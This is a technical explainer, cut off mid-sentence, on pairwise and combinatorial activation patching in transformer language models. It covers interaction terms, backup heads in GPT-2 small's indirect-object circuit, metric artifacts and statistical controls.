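# Pairwise and combinatorial activation patching in transformer circuits

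## What activation patching measures and what single patches miss

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces a part's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation on a different input, and records how the final output changes. Most studies patch one part at a time and rank the parts by the size of the change. This can miss parts that substitute for one another or work only together. To find such parts, researchers use pairwise and combinatorial patching, which replace the activations of two or more parts in the same run but require much more computing.

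Activation patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. These networks are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

### Heads, the residual stream and circuits

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. A final step converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The model holds a vector for each token position, and each layer adds to that vector. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream.

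Attention heads add much of the information in the residual stream. At each position, a head reads the stream there and at earlier positions, computes how much weight to put on each, gathers information accordingly and writes the result back into the stream (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Each layer also has a feedforward block, or MLP, which processes one position at a time and adds its output in the same way. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model often studied in this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. L9H9 means layer 9, head 9, counting from zero.

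Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs. So are the logits, if one ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step just before the end. The effects of removing individual components do not simply add up, however, because later components depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 9 reads what the heads in layers 0 to 8 have written, so removing an early head also changes what later heads do, and the measured effect of the removal includes these later changes.

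Here, a component is any part of the network that an experimenter can patch separately, usually one attention head. A circuit is the set of components and the connections between them that carries out a given behaviour.

### Two prompts, two directions

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations carry many pieces of information, including that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting an activation removes all of this information, while replacing it with its value on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. A patch therefore identifies components that handle the difference between the two prompts and misses components that treat both prompts alike.

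The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the matched corrupted prompt does not. Noising runs the clean prompt but replaces a component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt; the noising effect is the resulting loss of performance. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt but restores a component's clean activation; the denoising effect is the resulting gain. Roughly, noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising is currently the usual way to measure a component's importance, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026).

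Ablation is the wider term for removing a component's information, and it comes in three common forms. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to an average over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the value from another prompt. Resample ablation is the same as noising when the other prompt is the matched corrupted one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) rejects zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as a built-in constant. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in practice. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) cites the argument that zero and mean ablation both push the model too far from any state it could reach on real text.

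### The indirect object identification task

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). It can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The corrupted prompts keep the sentence frame but use three unrelated names, so no name repeats and nothing marks one of them as the answer.

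Their measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name outscores the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Taking a difference cancels the effect of components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that detect that some name should come next. The measure is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a head that adds 1 to the difference gets credit for about 1 regardless of what other components contribute. Probabilities lack this property. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also rises when a patch merely damages the model and lowers the wrong name's score.

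The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads in seven groups. "S" stands for the subject, here John.

| Group | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name repeats |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
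| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names too, but push their scores down |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

Single patches can miss the heads in the last row, because their role shows only after an experimenter has removed other heads.

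### Two components, three arrangements

Suppose, for example, that two heads, A and B, account for all of a behaviour. The logit difference is 4 when both heads have their clean values and 0 when both have their corrupted values. These two results don't determine the logit difference when one head is clean and the other is corrupted.

The mixed state still gives 4 if either head suffices (an OR arrangement), 0 if the behaviour requires both (AND), and 2 if each head adds its share. A patch's effect is the difference between this value and the value before patching.

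| Arrangement | Noising A, B, both: loss | Denoising A, B, both: gain |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0, 0, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| AND | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Additive | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 4 |

A researcher who noises one head at a time in the OR case finds neither head, although the two together are the whole mechanism. Denoising one head at a time finds both. In the AND case, noising finds both heads and denoising finds neither. Heimersheim and Nanda give the same analysis of logic gates and conclude that noising and denoising are not symmetric.

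The swap occurs because noising A and denoising B end in the same state, with A corrupted and B clean. Noising A starts from 4 and denoising B starts from 0, so the loss from the first and the gain from the second must sum to 4. If noising A has no effect, denoising B recovers the full 4, and if denoising B has no effect, noising A loses the full 4.

The joint effect alone does not distinguish the arrangements either, since it is 4 in every row. Comparing it with the sum of the single effects does distinguish them. Under noising, that sum is 0 for OR, 8 for AND and 4 for the additive pair. The interaction is the joint effect minus this sum.

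Two heads that both write directly to the output should have additive effects, because their contributions are summed. Even then, the choice of metric can hide the additivity. Suppose two heads have additive effects on the logits, but the metric is the probability of the correct name in a two-way choice. That probability is 98% in the intact model, 88% with either head noised, and 50% with both noised. Noising one head loses 10 points and noising both loses 48, which looks like redundancy but comes entirely from the nonlinear conversion of logits to probabilities.

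Real AND arrangements typically come from heads in series. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, because the neuron still receives a corrupted "Peace". Denoising the neuron alone restores everything, because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. So a series matches the AND row except that denoising the last component alone is enough to restore the output.

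The IOI circuit shows both patterns. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 prompt pairs. Denoising the name mover L9H9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head did, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The induction head L5H5 ranked second under noising but nineteenth under denoising, with a gain of just 0.020. A study that patched in only one direction would therefore greatly underrate one of these heads.

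Running both sweeps solves the problem for two components but can fail for three. Suppose the output is 4 when at least two of the three components are clean and 0 otherwise. Noising any one leaves two clean, so the loss is 0. Denoising any one leaves two corrupted, so the gain is also 0. Both sweeps find no effect, even though the three components together determine the output and noising any pair lowers the output by 4. This happens because a noising sweep tests each component with all the others clean, and a denoising sweep tests each with all the others corrupted. Neither sweep tests a component when some of the others are clean and some are corrupted.

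### Preemption and the two rock-throwers

Philosophers of causation encountered this problem long before activation patching existed. In David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Noising applies this test to a network. The standard problem case comes from Hall (2004), *Two Concepts of Causation*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the shattering, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, the shattering does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered the bottle.

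This is preemption. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) calls Suzy's throw the preempting cause and Billy's the preempted alternative, or "backup". He distinguishes these cases from symmetrical ones, in which nothing breaks the tie between two sufficient causes. Hall also distinguishes dependence from production, which suits interpretability rather well. Suzy's throw produces the shattering even though the shattering does not depend on it. A patch measures dependence, but someone who asks what a head does usually wants to know what it produces.

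*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this argument to neural networks. If two neurons can each drive a third close to its maximum, removing either one alone hardly changes the third, so a search over single neurons will miss both. This is the symmetrical case, in which both rocks strike together. Mueller's example of preemption is the backup head. The primary head cancels the backup's marginal effect while it is active, and the backup produces the behaviour once the primary is removed. Mueller argues that a single ablation will find the primary head but will not find the backup unless the primary has already been removed.

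The first half of that claim holds only if the backup compensates partially, a condition missing from the rock story. If the backup were perfect, removing the primary head would change nothing, and the experimenter would miss both heads. In real models, compensation tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda, who suggest thinking of backups as leaky OR gates, cite a measurement in which later components replaced about 0.7 of the removed component's contribution. With that figure, noising the primary head in the example above lowers the metric by 1.2 instead of 4, noising the backup alone has no effect, and noising both lowers it by 4. The backup's incremental effect once the primary is already noised is therefore 2.8. Single patches make the primary head look less than a third as important as it is, and the backup look irrelevant.

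All-or-nothing puzzles about bottles may have little force where effects come in degrees. Lewis's later theory moves in this direction, counting Suzy's throw as a cause because changing it would change when and how the bottle breaks, if not whether it breaks. Mueller grants that graded measures make partial causes easier to detect, but replies that researchers usually keep only the components above some threshold, which turns the graded scores back into a yes or no. A faster search may not justify missing a few components, because some kinds of behaviour may be more redundantly encoded than others, which would make the omissions biased rather than random. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how often the problem arises. Mueller acknowledged that in 2024 all the known cases were preemption, and nobody had yet demonstrated the symmetrical case in a large language model. The effects of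 similar components usually add up in these models, so each component can still be detected.

Even those may fit the rock story imperfectly. Billy's throw is an independent process that would have succeeded alone, whereas calling a component a backup suggests that it switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. Instead of deleting an upstream signal, they scaled it in steps from its normal strength through zero to its reverse, and measured what downstream components contributed at each step. The contribution of a component that switches on would stay flat and then jump, while that of a component already opposing the signal would change in proportion to it, giving a straight line. On a true-or-false judgement task in four models, 68 of the 81 downstream units they tested had a reliable slope, and most of these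 opposed the signal in the intact model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal.

If that account is right, self-repair (the apparent compensation of later components for an earlier loss) is closer to the release of suppression than to a separate backup taking over. This changes the description of the mechanism, but a single patch still understates the primary component's contribution, because the measured loss is that contribution minus whatever the other components restore.

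### Why a ranking of single effects does not describe a set

Researchers usually rank components by their individual scores, then treat the top-ranked ones as a circuit or remove them all together to see what breaks. Both steps assume that the individual effects predict the joint effect.

Suppose the OR pair is joined by a third head, C, which independently contributes 1, so the intact output is 5. Noising each head separately gives C a score of 1 and A and B scores of 0. Removing A and C, a pair tied for the highest combined score, lowers the output by 1, while removing the two lowest-ranked heads, A and B, lowers it by 4. In an AND pair, single-head scores instead overestimate the joint effect. The two heads score 4 each, which adds up to 8, but removing both lowers the output by only 4 because the second removal has no further effect.

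The same thing can happen to whole circuits. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to perform the task. A researcher who finds one circuit can show that it fully reproduces the model's behaviour, even though it is only half of the mechanism.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, in general, the noising effect of a set of components equals the sum of the single noising effects plus one further term for every subset of two or more components. No single patch measures any of these further terms. There is one such term for two components and 67,108,837 for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

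Most interactions between components may well be negligible. Heimersheim and Nanda report that patching effects are mostly additive when measured in logits, and Ferrando and colleagues describe work by Shah and others in which a linear function of the components predicted the effects of intervening on subsets quite well. But that function's weights come from interventions on subsets, so its success is not evidence that scores from patching one component at a time are reliable. A list of single-patch effects looks the same whether the missing interaction terms are all close to zero or large enough to reverse the ranking, and only patching components jointly can distinguish these cases.

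## How a pairwise patching experiment is designed and read

A pairwise experiment runs the model four times on the same prompt: with neither component patched, with only A patched, with only B patched, and with both patched. Let Y(∅), Y(A), Y(B) and Y(AB) be the logit differences in these runs. Under noising, the unpatched run is the clean one and an effect is a loss, so A's single effect is

E(A) = Y(∅) − Y(A)

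and the joint effect is E(AB) = Y(∅) − Y(AB). The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects:

I(AB) = E(AB) − E(A) − E(B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(∅) − Y(AB)

The incremental effect of A given B is the further loss from patching A when B already has its corrupted value:

E(A | B) = Y(B) − Y(AB)

When B is already patched, the effect of patching A is Y(B) − Y(AB). Subtracting A's single effect, Y(∅) − Y(A), gives Y(B) − Y(AB) − Y(∅) + Y(A), which is the interaction again. The interaction is therefore the change in A's effect once B is patched and, because the formula is symmetric, also the change in B's effect once A is patched. Under denoising, the unpatched run uses the corrupted prompt and effects are gains, so E(A) becomes Y(A) − Y(∅). The interaction is still the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects.

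Vaidyanathan and colleagues work through an example in GPT-2 small. Each prompt describes an event that lasted from, for example, the year 1732 to the year 17–, and the model should complete the second date with a number above 32. The metric is the average logit of the correct endings minus the average logit of the incorrect ones. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the metric by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two single effects. The incremental effect is therefore 0.590 for the layer 1 MLP when the layer 2 MLP is already ablated, and 0.733 for the layer 2 MLP when the layer 1 MLP is already ablated, each 0.216 larger than the effect of ablating that MLP alone.

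### What the sign suggests

| Interaction | Under noising | Under denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Either component can do the job (OR, backup) | The behaviour needs both (AND) |
| Near zero | Separate contributions, or interactions that cancel across prompts | The same, or A feeds B but B also needs another input |
| Negative | The behaviour needs both, or one works through the other | Either can do the job, or one works through the other |

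The interaction changes sign because noising starts from the clean run and denoising starts from the corrupted run. Suppose that A and B account for the whole difference between the prompts and that neither feeds into the other. Both experiments then produce the same four states: both clean, only A clean, only B clean, and both corrupted. The noising formula adds the two mixed states and subtracts the other two, and the denoising formula does the opposite, so the interactions are equal in size and opposite in sign. In a real model the match is only approximate, because the other components start clean in noising and corrupted in denoising.

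A chain does not follow the pattern. Suppose B reads only A, and B alone writes the answer, contributing 4. Noising A, B or both loses 4, and denoising A, B or both restores 4, so the interaction is −4 for both noising and denoising. If B also needs an input that stays corrupted, as the neuron did in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, denoising A alone restores nothing and the denoising interaction is zero.

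Even with the direction fixed, different mechanisms can produce an interaction of the same sign. The negative name mover L10H7 lowers the correct name's logit, so noising it raises the logit difference by 1.25. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising L10H7 raised it by only 0.62 when the S-inhibition head L8H6 was already noised. Counted as losses in logit difference, these effects are −1.25 and −0.62, and the interaction is +0.63. A head and its backup would also give a positive interaction, but these two heads don't substitute for each other. L10H7's suppression of the correct name depends partly on L8H6. Interpreting the interaction therefore requires the single and incremental effects as well as their difference.

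Papers also use the word "redundancy" in different ways. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, ablates attention heads and MLP neurons separately and together, and calls a positive interaction "coupling" and a negative one "redundancy". In its clearest case, the model AlphaMed-8B, the interaction was −1.806 against an additive expectation of about 7.6. By the logic of the table, a negative interaction under ablation points to components that the behaviour needs together or that lie on one path. "Redundancy" in this sense means that the damage from the two ablations overlaps, so the second adds little. The word can also mean that the components are substitutes, in which case most of the damage comes with the second ablation. The formula for the interaction is therefore a more reliable basis for comparing papers than the label.

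### Interactions that come from the metric

The previous section gave one case in which additive effects on the logits looked redundant when measured in probabilities. The same two heads can also look additive or mutually dependent, depending on how confident the model is to begin with. Suppose that noising either head lowers the logit difference by 2 and noising both lowers it by 4, so the interaction in logits is zero. In a two-way choice, the losses in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points, are:

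| Logit difference before patching | Either head noised | Both noised | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 48 | +28 |
| 2 | 38 | 76 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 68 | −24 |

Probability changes slowly with the logits when it is near 0 or 1, and quickly in between. If a model is confident in its answer, the first patch therefore lowers the answer's probability only slightly, and the second lowers it much more. With a less confident model, the first patch alone can remove most of the probability.

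The choice of metric matters in real models too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared probability with logit difference. Probability gave far more weight to the subject's last token, with a ratio of 4.33 against 1.22 for logit difference under one form of corruption, and 1.74 against 0.77 under another. An interaction that appears only in probabilities or accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

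### Three or more components

Three components need eight runs, one for each choice of which to patch. Each pair has its own interaction, and the three together have a further one, which is whatever the single effects and pair interactions leave over:

I(ABC) = E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(AC) − E(BC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

The joint effect is then

E(ABC) = E(A) + E(B) + E(C) + I(AB) + I(AC) + I(BC) + I(ABC)

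This is the inclusion-exclusion or Möbius expansion. For a larger set T, the interaction I(T) is the sum of the joint effects of all subsets of T, with a plus sign if the subset's size differs from T's by an even number and a minus sign if it differs by an odd one. The expansion is an identity that holds for any eight numbers, so a good fit is no evidence for a mechanism, and the informative result is which terms are large.

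The earlier two-out-of-three example shows why testing pairs may not be enough. The single noising effects are 0 and each pair interaction is 4, which add up to a predicted loss of 12 when all three components are noised. The actual loss is only 4, so the three-way term is −8. If any one of the three components suffices, all single effects and pair interactions are zero and the three-way term accounts for the whole loss of 4, so a researcher who noised every pair would find no effect.

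*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the full design on a transformer trained on gene-expression data. It measures all seven ablations (A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC) for each of eight triplets of internal features in 200 cells. Together with the unablated run, these measurements provide every term in the expansion.

A cheaper design gives up the separate terms. The incremental effect of A once B and C are patched is

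E(A | BC) = E(ABC) − E(BC) = E(A) + I(AB) + I(AC) + I(ABC)

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, more generally, the change in a component's effect after removing a set equals the sum of all its interactions, of every order, with members of that set. Measuring this change for the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small after removing the three name movers takes 284 runs per prompt: two shared reference runs and two for each candidate. However, large interactions of opposite sign can cancel, and a large total doesn't show which members of the set are responsible.

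### Costs and screening

GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. All pairs reuse the same unpatched run and 144 single-head runs, so a full pairwise sweep takes 10,441 runs per prompt, or about 10 million for 1,000 prompts. Adding every triple raises the total for 1,000 prompts to nearly 500 million. Llama 3.1-8B, still a small model by current standards, has 1,024 heads and therefore 523,776 pairs. Testing every subset is feasible only for a handful of components. Ten heads have 1,024 subsets, while the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million.

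Patching each head alone and testing combinations only among the highest scorers reduces the number of tests. Keeping 26 heads, for example, leaves 325 pairs. But under noising, this screen removes both heads of an OR pair, which are the heads the pairwise test is meant to find.

Refining the single-head score does not necessarily help. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same derivatives (how the output responds to small changes in the component) and the same single-ablation effect. Any score that uses only this information must rank them equally, although only the backup matters once the primary set is ablated. The proof shows only that such cases can exist, and it assumes perfect dormancy. Backups in real models usually leave some trace, though it can be faint. Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues (2026)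 report in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that three heads in a ten-head IOI circuit (L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11), two of them name movers, show almost no effect when patched singly but contribute through pairs.

Screening in both directions is an improvement because denoising finds the OR pairs that noising misses, and it adds only 144 patched runs per prompt. Screening by incremental effect works when the researcher already knows part of the circuit. Researchers can also use what they know about the heads' functions to narrow the search, as Wang and colleagues did when they chose which groups to knock out in the original IOI study.

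Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, encountered the screening problem in a small Qwen model solving arithmetic word problems. Their clean prompt led the model to write out its reasoning, and their corrupted prompt led it to answer directly. Restoring single heads produced no meaningful shift towards the clean output, but restoring the top-scoring heads for each part of speech in the written reasoning all together did. They infer that the heads carry the information through coordinated interaction. This inference seems premature, because many small additive effects would also be negligible individually and large together. Only comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects can distinguish the two explanations. They also chose the candidate heads by ranking single effects that they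 had found too small to matter individually, so they may have missed heads that work only in combination.

### Controls and statistics

All four runs should use the same prompts so that the researcher can compute an interaction for each prompt. Prompts differ widely in their baseline logit difference, and these differences cancel in the per-prompt interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do this for 1,000 prompt pairs and take the average with a 95% confidence interval. For the two MLPs above, the average interaction is 0.216 ± 0.013. Individual prompts vary much more than this interval for the average might suggest. It implies a standard deviation of about 0.21 across prompts, so one prompt could easily show twice the average interaction or none at all.

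The interval has to be for the interaction itself, because the interaction can be uncertain even when the four effects used to calculate it are measured precisely. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) has figures that show this, although the study asked a different question. The model, Gemma 2-2B, had to complete three-token patterns in which the last token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Wessel patched activations from prompts with ten worked examples into prompts with none, for seven heads that infer the rule, nine that retrieve the token, and both groups together.

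| Rule | Neither group | Rule heads | Retrieval heads | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 1.0% | 31.0% | 17.5% | 56.0% | +8.5 points |
| ABB | 7.5% | 41.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% | −4.0 points |

Neither interaction differs clearly from zero, so the results don't clearly show cooperation in the first row or overlap in the second. Each accuracy comes from 200 prompts, and treating the four conditions as independent samples gives 95% margins of about 11 and 12 points on the interactions. A prompt-by-prompt analysis could narrow the margins, but accuracy would remain a poor metric for additivity.

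Another danger is that any patch of the same size would have had the same effect. When Wessel replaced an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the circuit, accuracy on ABA stayed at 0.5%, compared with 56% for the circuit heads. Matching only the number of heads is a fairly weak control, because patching random heads usually does less damage than patching circuit heads, and a badly damaged model may respond differently to the next patch. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three name movers in damage to the task, overall change in the output, and depth in the network. Removing these sets identified the known backup heads no better than chance. Removing a head can also rescale everything downstream, so they reran their ablations with the normalisation factors held at their clean values. The known backups kept about 80% of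 the increase in their effects, so rescaling was not the main cause of that increase.

The source of the patched activations needs a separate control. If activations from an unrelated prompt restore the behaviour equally well, they carry something more general than the information being tested. When Wessel took the rule heads' activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, ABA accuracy reached 23%, compared with 31% from the matched prompt. Most of the effect therefore reflects the rule, and some of it reflects the particular tokens. Dura and colleagues likewise found that activations from a different word problem had a weaker but still meaningful effect, and that random activations had none.

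A sweep over many pairs also produces chance findings. With 10,296 pairs and the usual 5% threshold, about 515 would pass even if no interactions existed. Wessel corrects for this across heads with a method that extends easily to pairs. It randomly flips the sign of each prompt pair's scores, recomputes every head's average, and records the largest average in the model, repeating this 5,000 times. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of these maxima. For interactions, the test assumes that positive and negative values are equally likely when there is no real effect. A pair selected on one set of prompts should still have its interaction measured on fresh ones, because the top pair in a large search tends to look stronger than it is.

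Ratios can mislead when the denominator is small. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* divides each interaction by the additive expectation, and its largest ratio, +0.678, comes from dividing an interaction of 0.122 by 0.180. AlphaMed-8B has an interaction fifteen times larger, but its ratio is only −0.237. The paper bases its main observation on the undivided interaction and does not interpret the smaller interactions, up to 0.36, because they lack replication.

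### Two heads or the connection between them

Patching a head changes what every later component reads from it, while path patching changes what only one chosen component reads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) does this by rewriting the network's computation so that each reader of a component has its own copy of that component, then feeding the alternative prompt only to the copies on the chosen path.

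Suppose that A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and also causes B to add 3. Noising A lowers the logit difference by 4, noising B lowers it by 3, and noising both lowers it by 4, so the interaction is −3. Now suppose instead that A and B are unconnected, that A again adds 1 directly, and that a later component C adds 3 only if both A and B are clean. The four runs give the same results as before. Noising only the connection from A to B distinguishes the two networks, because it lowers the logit difference by 3 in the first and leaves it unchanged in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly note that patching whole components cannot distinguish a component that passes on another's signal from one that reads the signal only to boost or cancel it, but path patching can.

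The effects of patching separate connections also may not add up. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a simple account of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer transformer. A head has three inputs: queries and keys, which set where it attends, and values, which set what it copies. Patching the connections that are unimportant under this account, one input at a time, left 35.9% of the behaviour unexplained for values, 51.3% for queries and 46.7% for keys. Patching all three sets together left 71.8% unexplained, well below the sum of 133.9%. This gap is not an interaction in the strict sense, because the measure averages absolute changes in the model's loss.

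### A two-head experiment from a forum

In 2026 a data scientist posted a small experiment to an online forum, calling it a first serious attempt at interpretability. It is a useful exercise because the interaction is large and the design is simple. The model is Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. The clean prompt lists four fruits and then counts off a peach, an orange and a grape, so the missing fruit is the mango. The corrupted prompt counts off a mango instead of the orange, so the missing fruit is the orange. The metric is the logit of "Mango" minus the logit of "Orange", and the data scientist restored clean activations from layer 12 in the corrupted run.

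| Restored in layer 12 | Share of the gap closed | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | −10.72 |
| Head 4 | 17.2% | −7.27 |
| Head 9 | 17.2% | −7.27 |
| Heads 4 and 9 | 74.8% | +4.29 |
| All 16 heads | 79.9% | +5.32 |

The clean logit difference is +9.35, so the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 20.07. Restoring both heads recovers 74.8% of that gap, while their single effects sum to 34.4%, so the interaction is 40.4 percentage points, or 8.1 logits. Once either head is restored, restoring the other adds 57.6 points, more than three times its effect alone. The interaction can't come from converting logits to probabilities, because the metric is a logit difference.

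Under denoising, a positive interaction suggests that the model needs both heads. The author also proposes that head 9 tracks the structure of the count and supplies context that head 4 uses to find the missing fruit, because head 9 attends mostly to the word "Man" and the digits, whereas head 4 attends more to the fruits. But the heads of one layer all read the same input and write their outputs afterwards, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues set out in their proofs, so neither head can use the other's output within layer 12, and the two signals must combine later. The author's figures fit this. In the clean run, head 4's direct contribution favours "Mango" over "Orange" by only about 0.15 logits, while restoring the head moves the output by 3.45, so nearly all of its effect passes through later components. One of these components may need two different kinds of information, or it may respond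 only when a single kind of signal is strong enough, in which case the two heads could be doing the same job.

The author also set the output of all the layer 12 heads to zero. On the clean prompt, 92.6% of the logit difference remained. On the corrupted prompt, the logit difference went from −10.72 to +0.08, erasing the model's preference for "Orange". The author attributes this to every other path already carrying the corrupted answer, but then the preference for "Orange" should have remained. A simpler possibility is that the rest of the model favors "Mango", the last fruit in the list, on both prompts. Reversing the roles of the fruits would test this.

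All these figures come from one pair of prompts, which the author also used to choose the layer and the heads. The post gives no interval and no results for the other 119 pairs of heads in the layer or for a patch from an unrelated prompt. Two of the scores also need checking. The MLP in layer 12 has the same 17.2% score as each of the two heads, which may be a coincidence. The MLP in layer 0 scores 99.5%. The author attributes this to a patch that hardly changed the output, but a patch that changed nothing would score 0%. More likely, the patch covered the position of the swapped fruit and in effect changed the prompt. The post specifies that the layer-by-layer sweep of the residual stream patched the final position, but it doesn't specify which positions the head patches covered, and the meaning of the pair's result depends on this.

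So the experiment supports the claim that, on one prompt pair, restoring two heads together did far more than their individual effects predicted. It can't establish how often this happens, even for this model and task, or that the heads have complementary roles. A proper test would take little compute. Measuring every pair of heads in layer 12 takes 137 runs per prompt, or 27,400 for 200 prompts with different fruits and orders, and the author ran this model on a personal computer.

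## Group knockouts that revealed backup heads

In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that seemed to supply the answer in the IOI task, and GPT-2 small still answered almost as well as before. This was the first known example of self-repair in a language model. They found it by simultaneously knocking out a group of heads whose shared function they already understood.

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

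They began at the output and worked backwards with path patching. Their version takes four runs. The first two record every head's output on an IOI prompt and on the matched prompt with three unrelated names. The third uses the IOI prompt but replaces one head's output with its output from the three-name prompt, holds all other heads at their original outputs, and records the input a chosen receiver would then get. The last run gives the receiver this altered input and recomputes everything after it. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the change in the logit difference is the head's direct effect, the part of its influence that passes through no other head.

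Only a few heads had large direct effects. Patching L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. The first three are the name movers, which gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues then patched the paths into the name movers' queries, which led them to the S-inhibition heads, and from there they traced the circuit back to the heads that detect the repeated "John".

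Several heads seemed to do each job in the circuit. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three they had found, replacing each head's output with its average over three-name prompts with the same sentence template. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong and colleagues later saw a similarly small fall, from 2.57 to 2.29, using zero ablation.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the first path-patching sweep with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less, and one of them, L10H7, began to raise it. From the heads that raised the logit difference and belonged to no other group, they kept the eight with a direct effect above 2% and named them backup name movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary.

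Before the knockout, four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one (L11H2) attends more to the first "John", and one (L9H7) attends to the second. The 2% threshold applied to the size of a head's direct effect after the knockout, not its growth, so a head that was already contributing before it could qualify.

Two of the eight heads cannot have responded to the knockout. L9H0 and L9H7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so they never receive the name movers' outputs. The knockout could change these two heads' direct effects only through later processing, by MLPs or the final normalisation. The label "backup" therefore fits some of the eight heads better than others. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues remeasured them in 2026, three had about the same effect with or without the name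 movers.

### Testing for missing heads

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when every head outside X is mean-ablated, let M be the full set of heads, and let C be the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues first measured faithfulness, the gap |F(M) − F(C)|. It was 0.46, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

A simpler circuit built for comparison contains only the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, two previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. These 13 heads include no backups or negative name movers, yet the faithfulness gap was only 0.1, which makes this circuit better than the one with backups on faithfulness alone.

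Completeness is a stricter criterion. A circuit is complete if it and the model still perform alike after the same knockout. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

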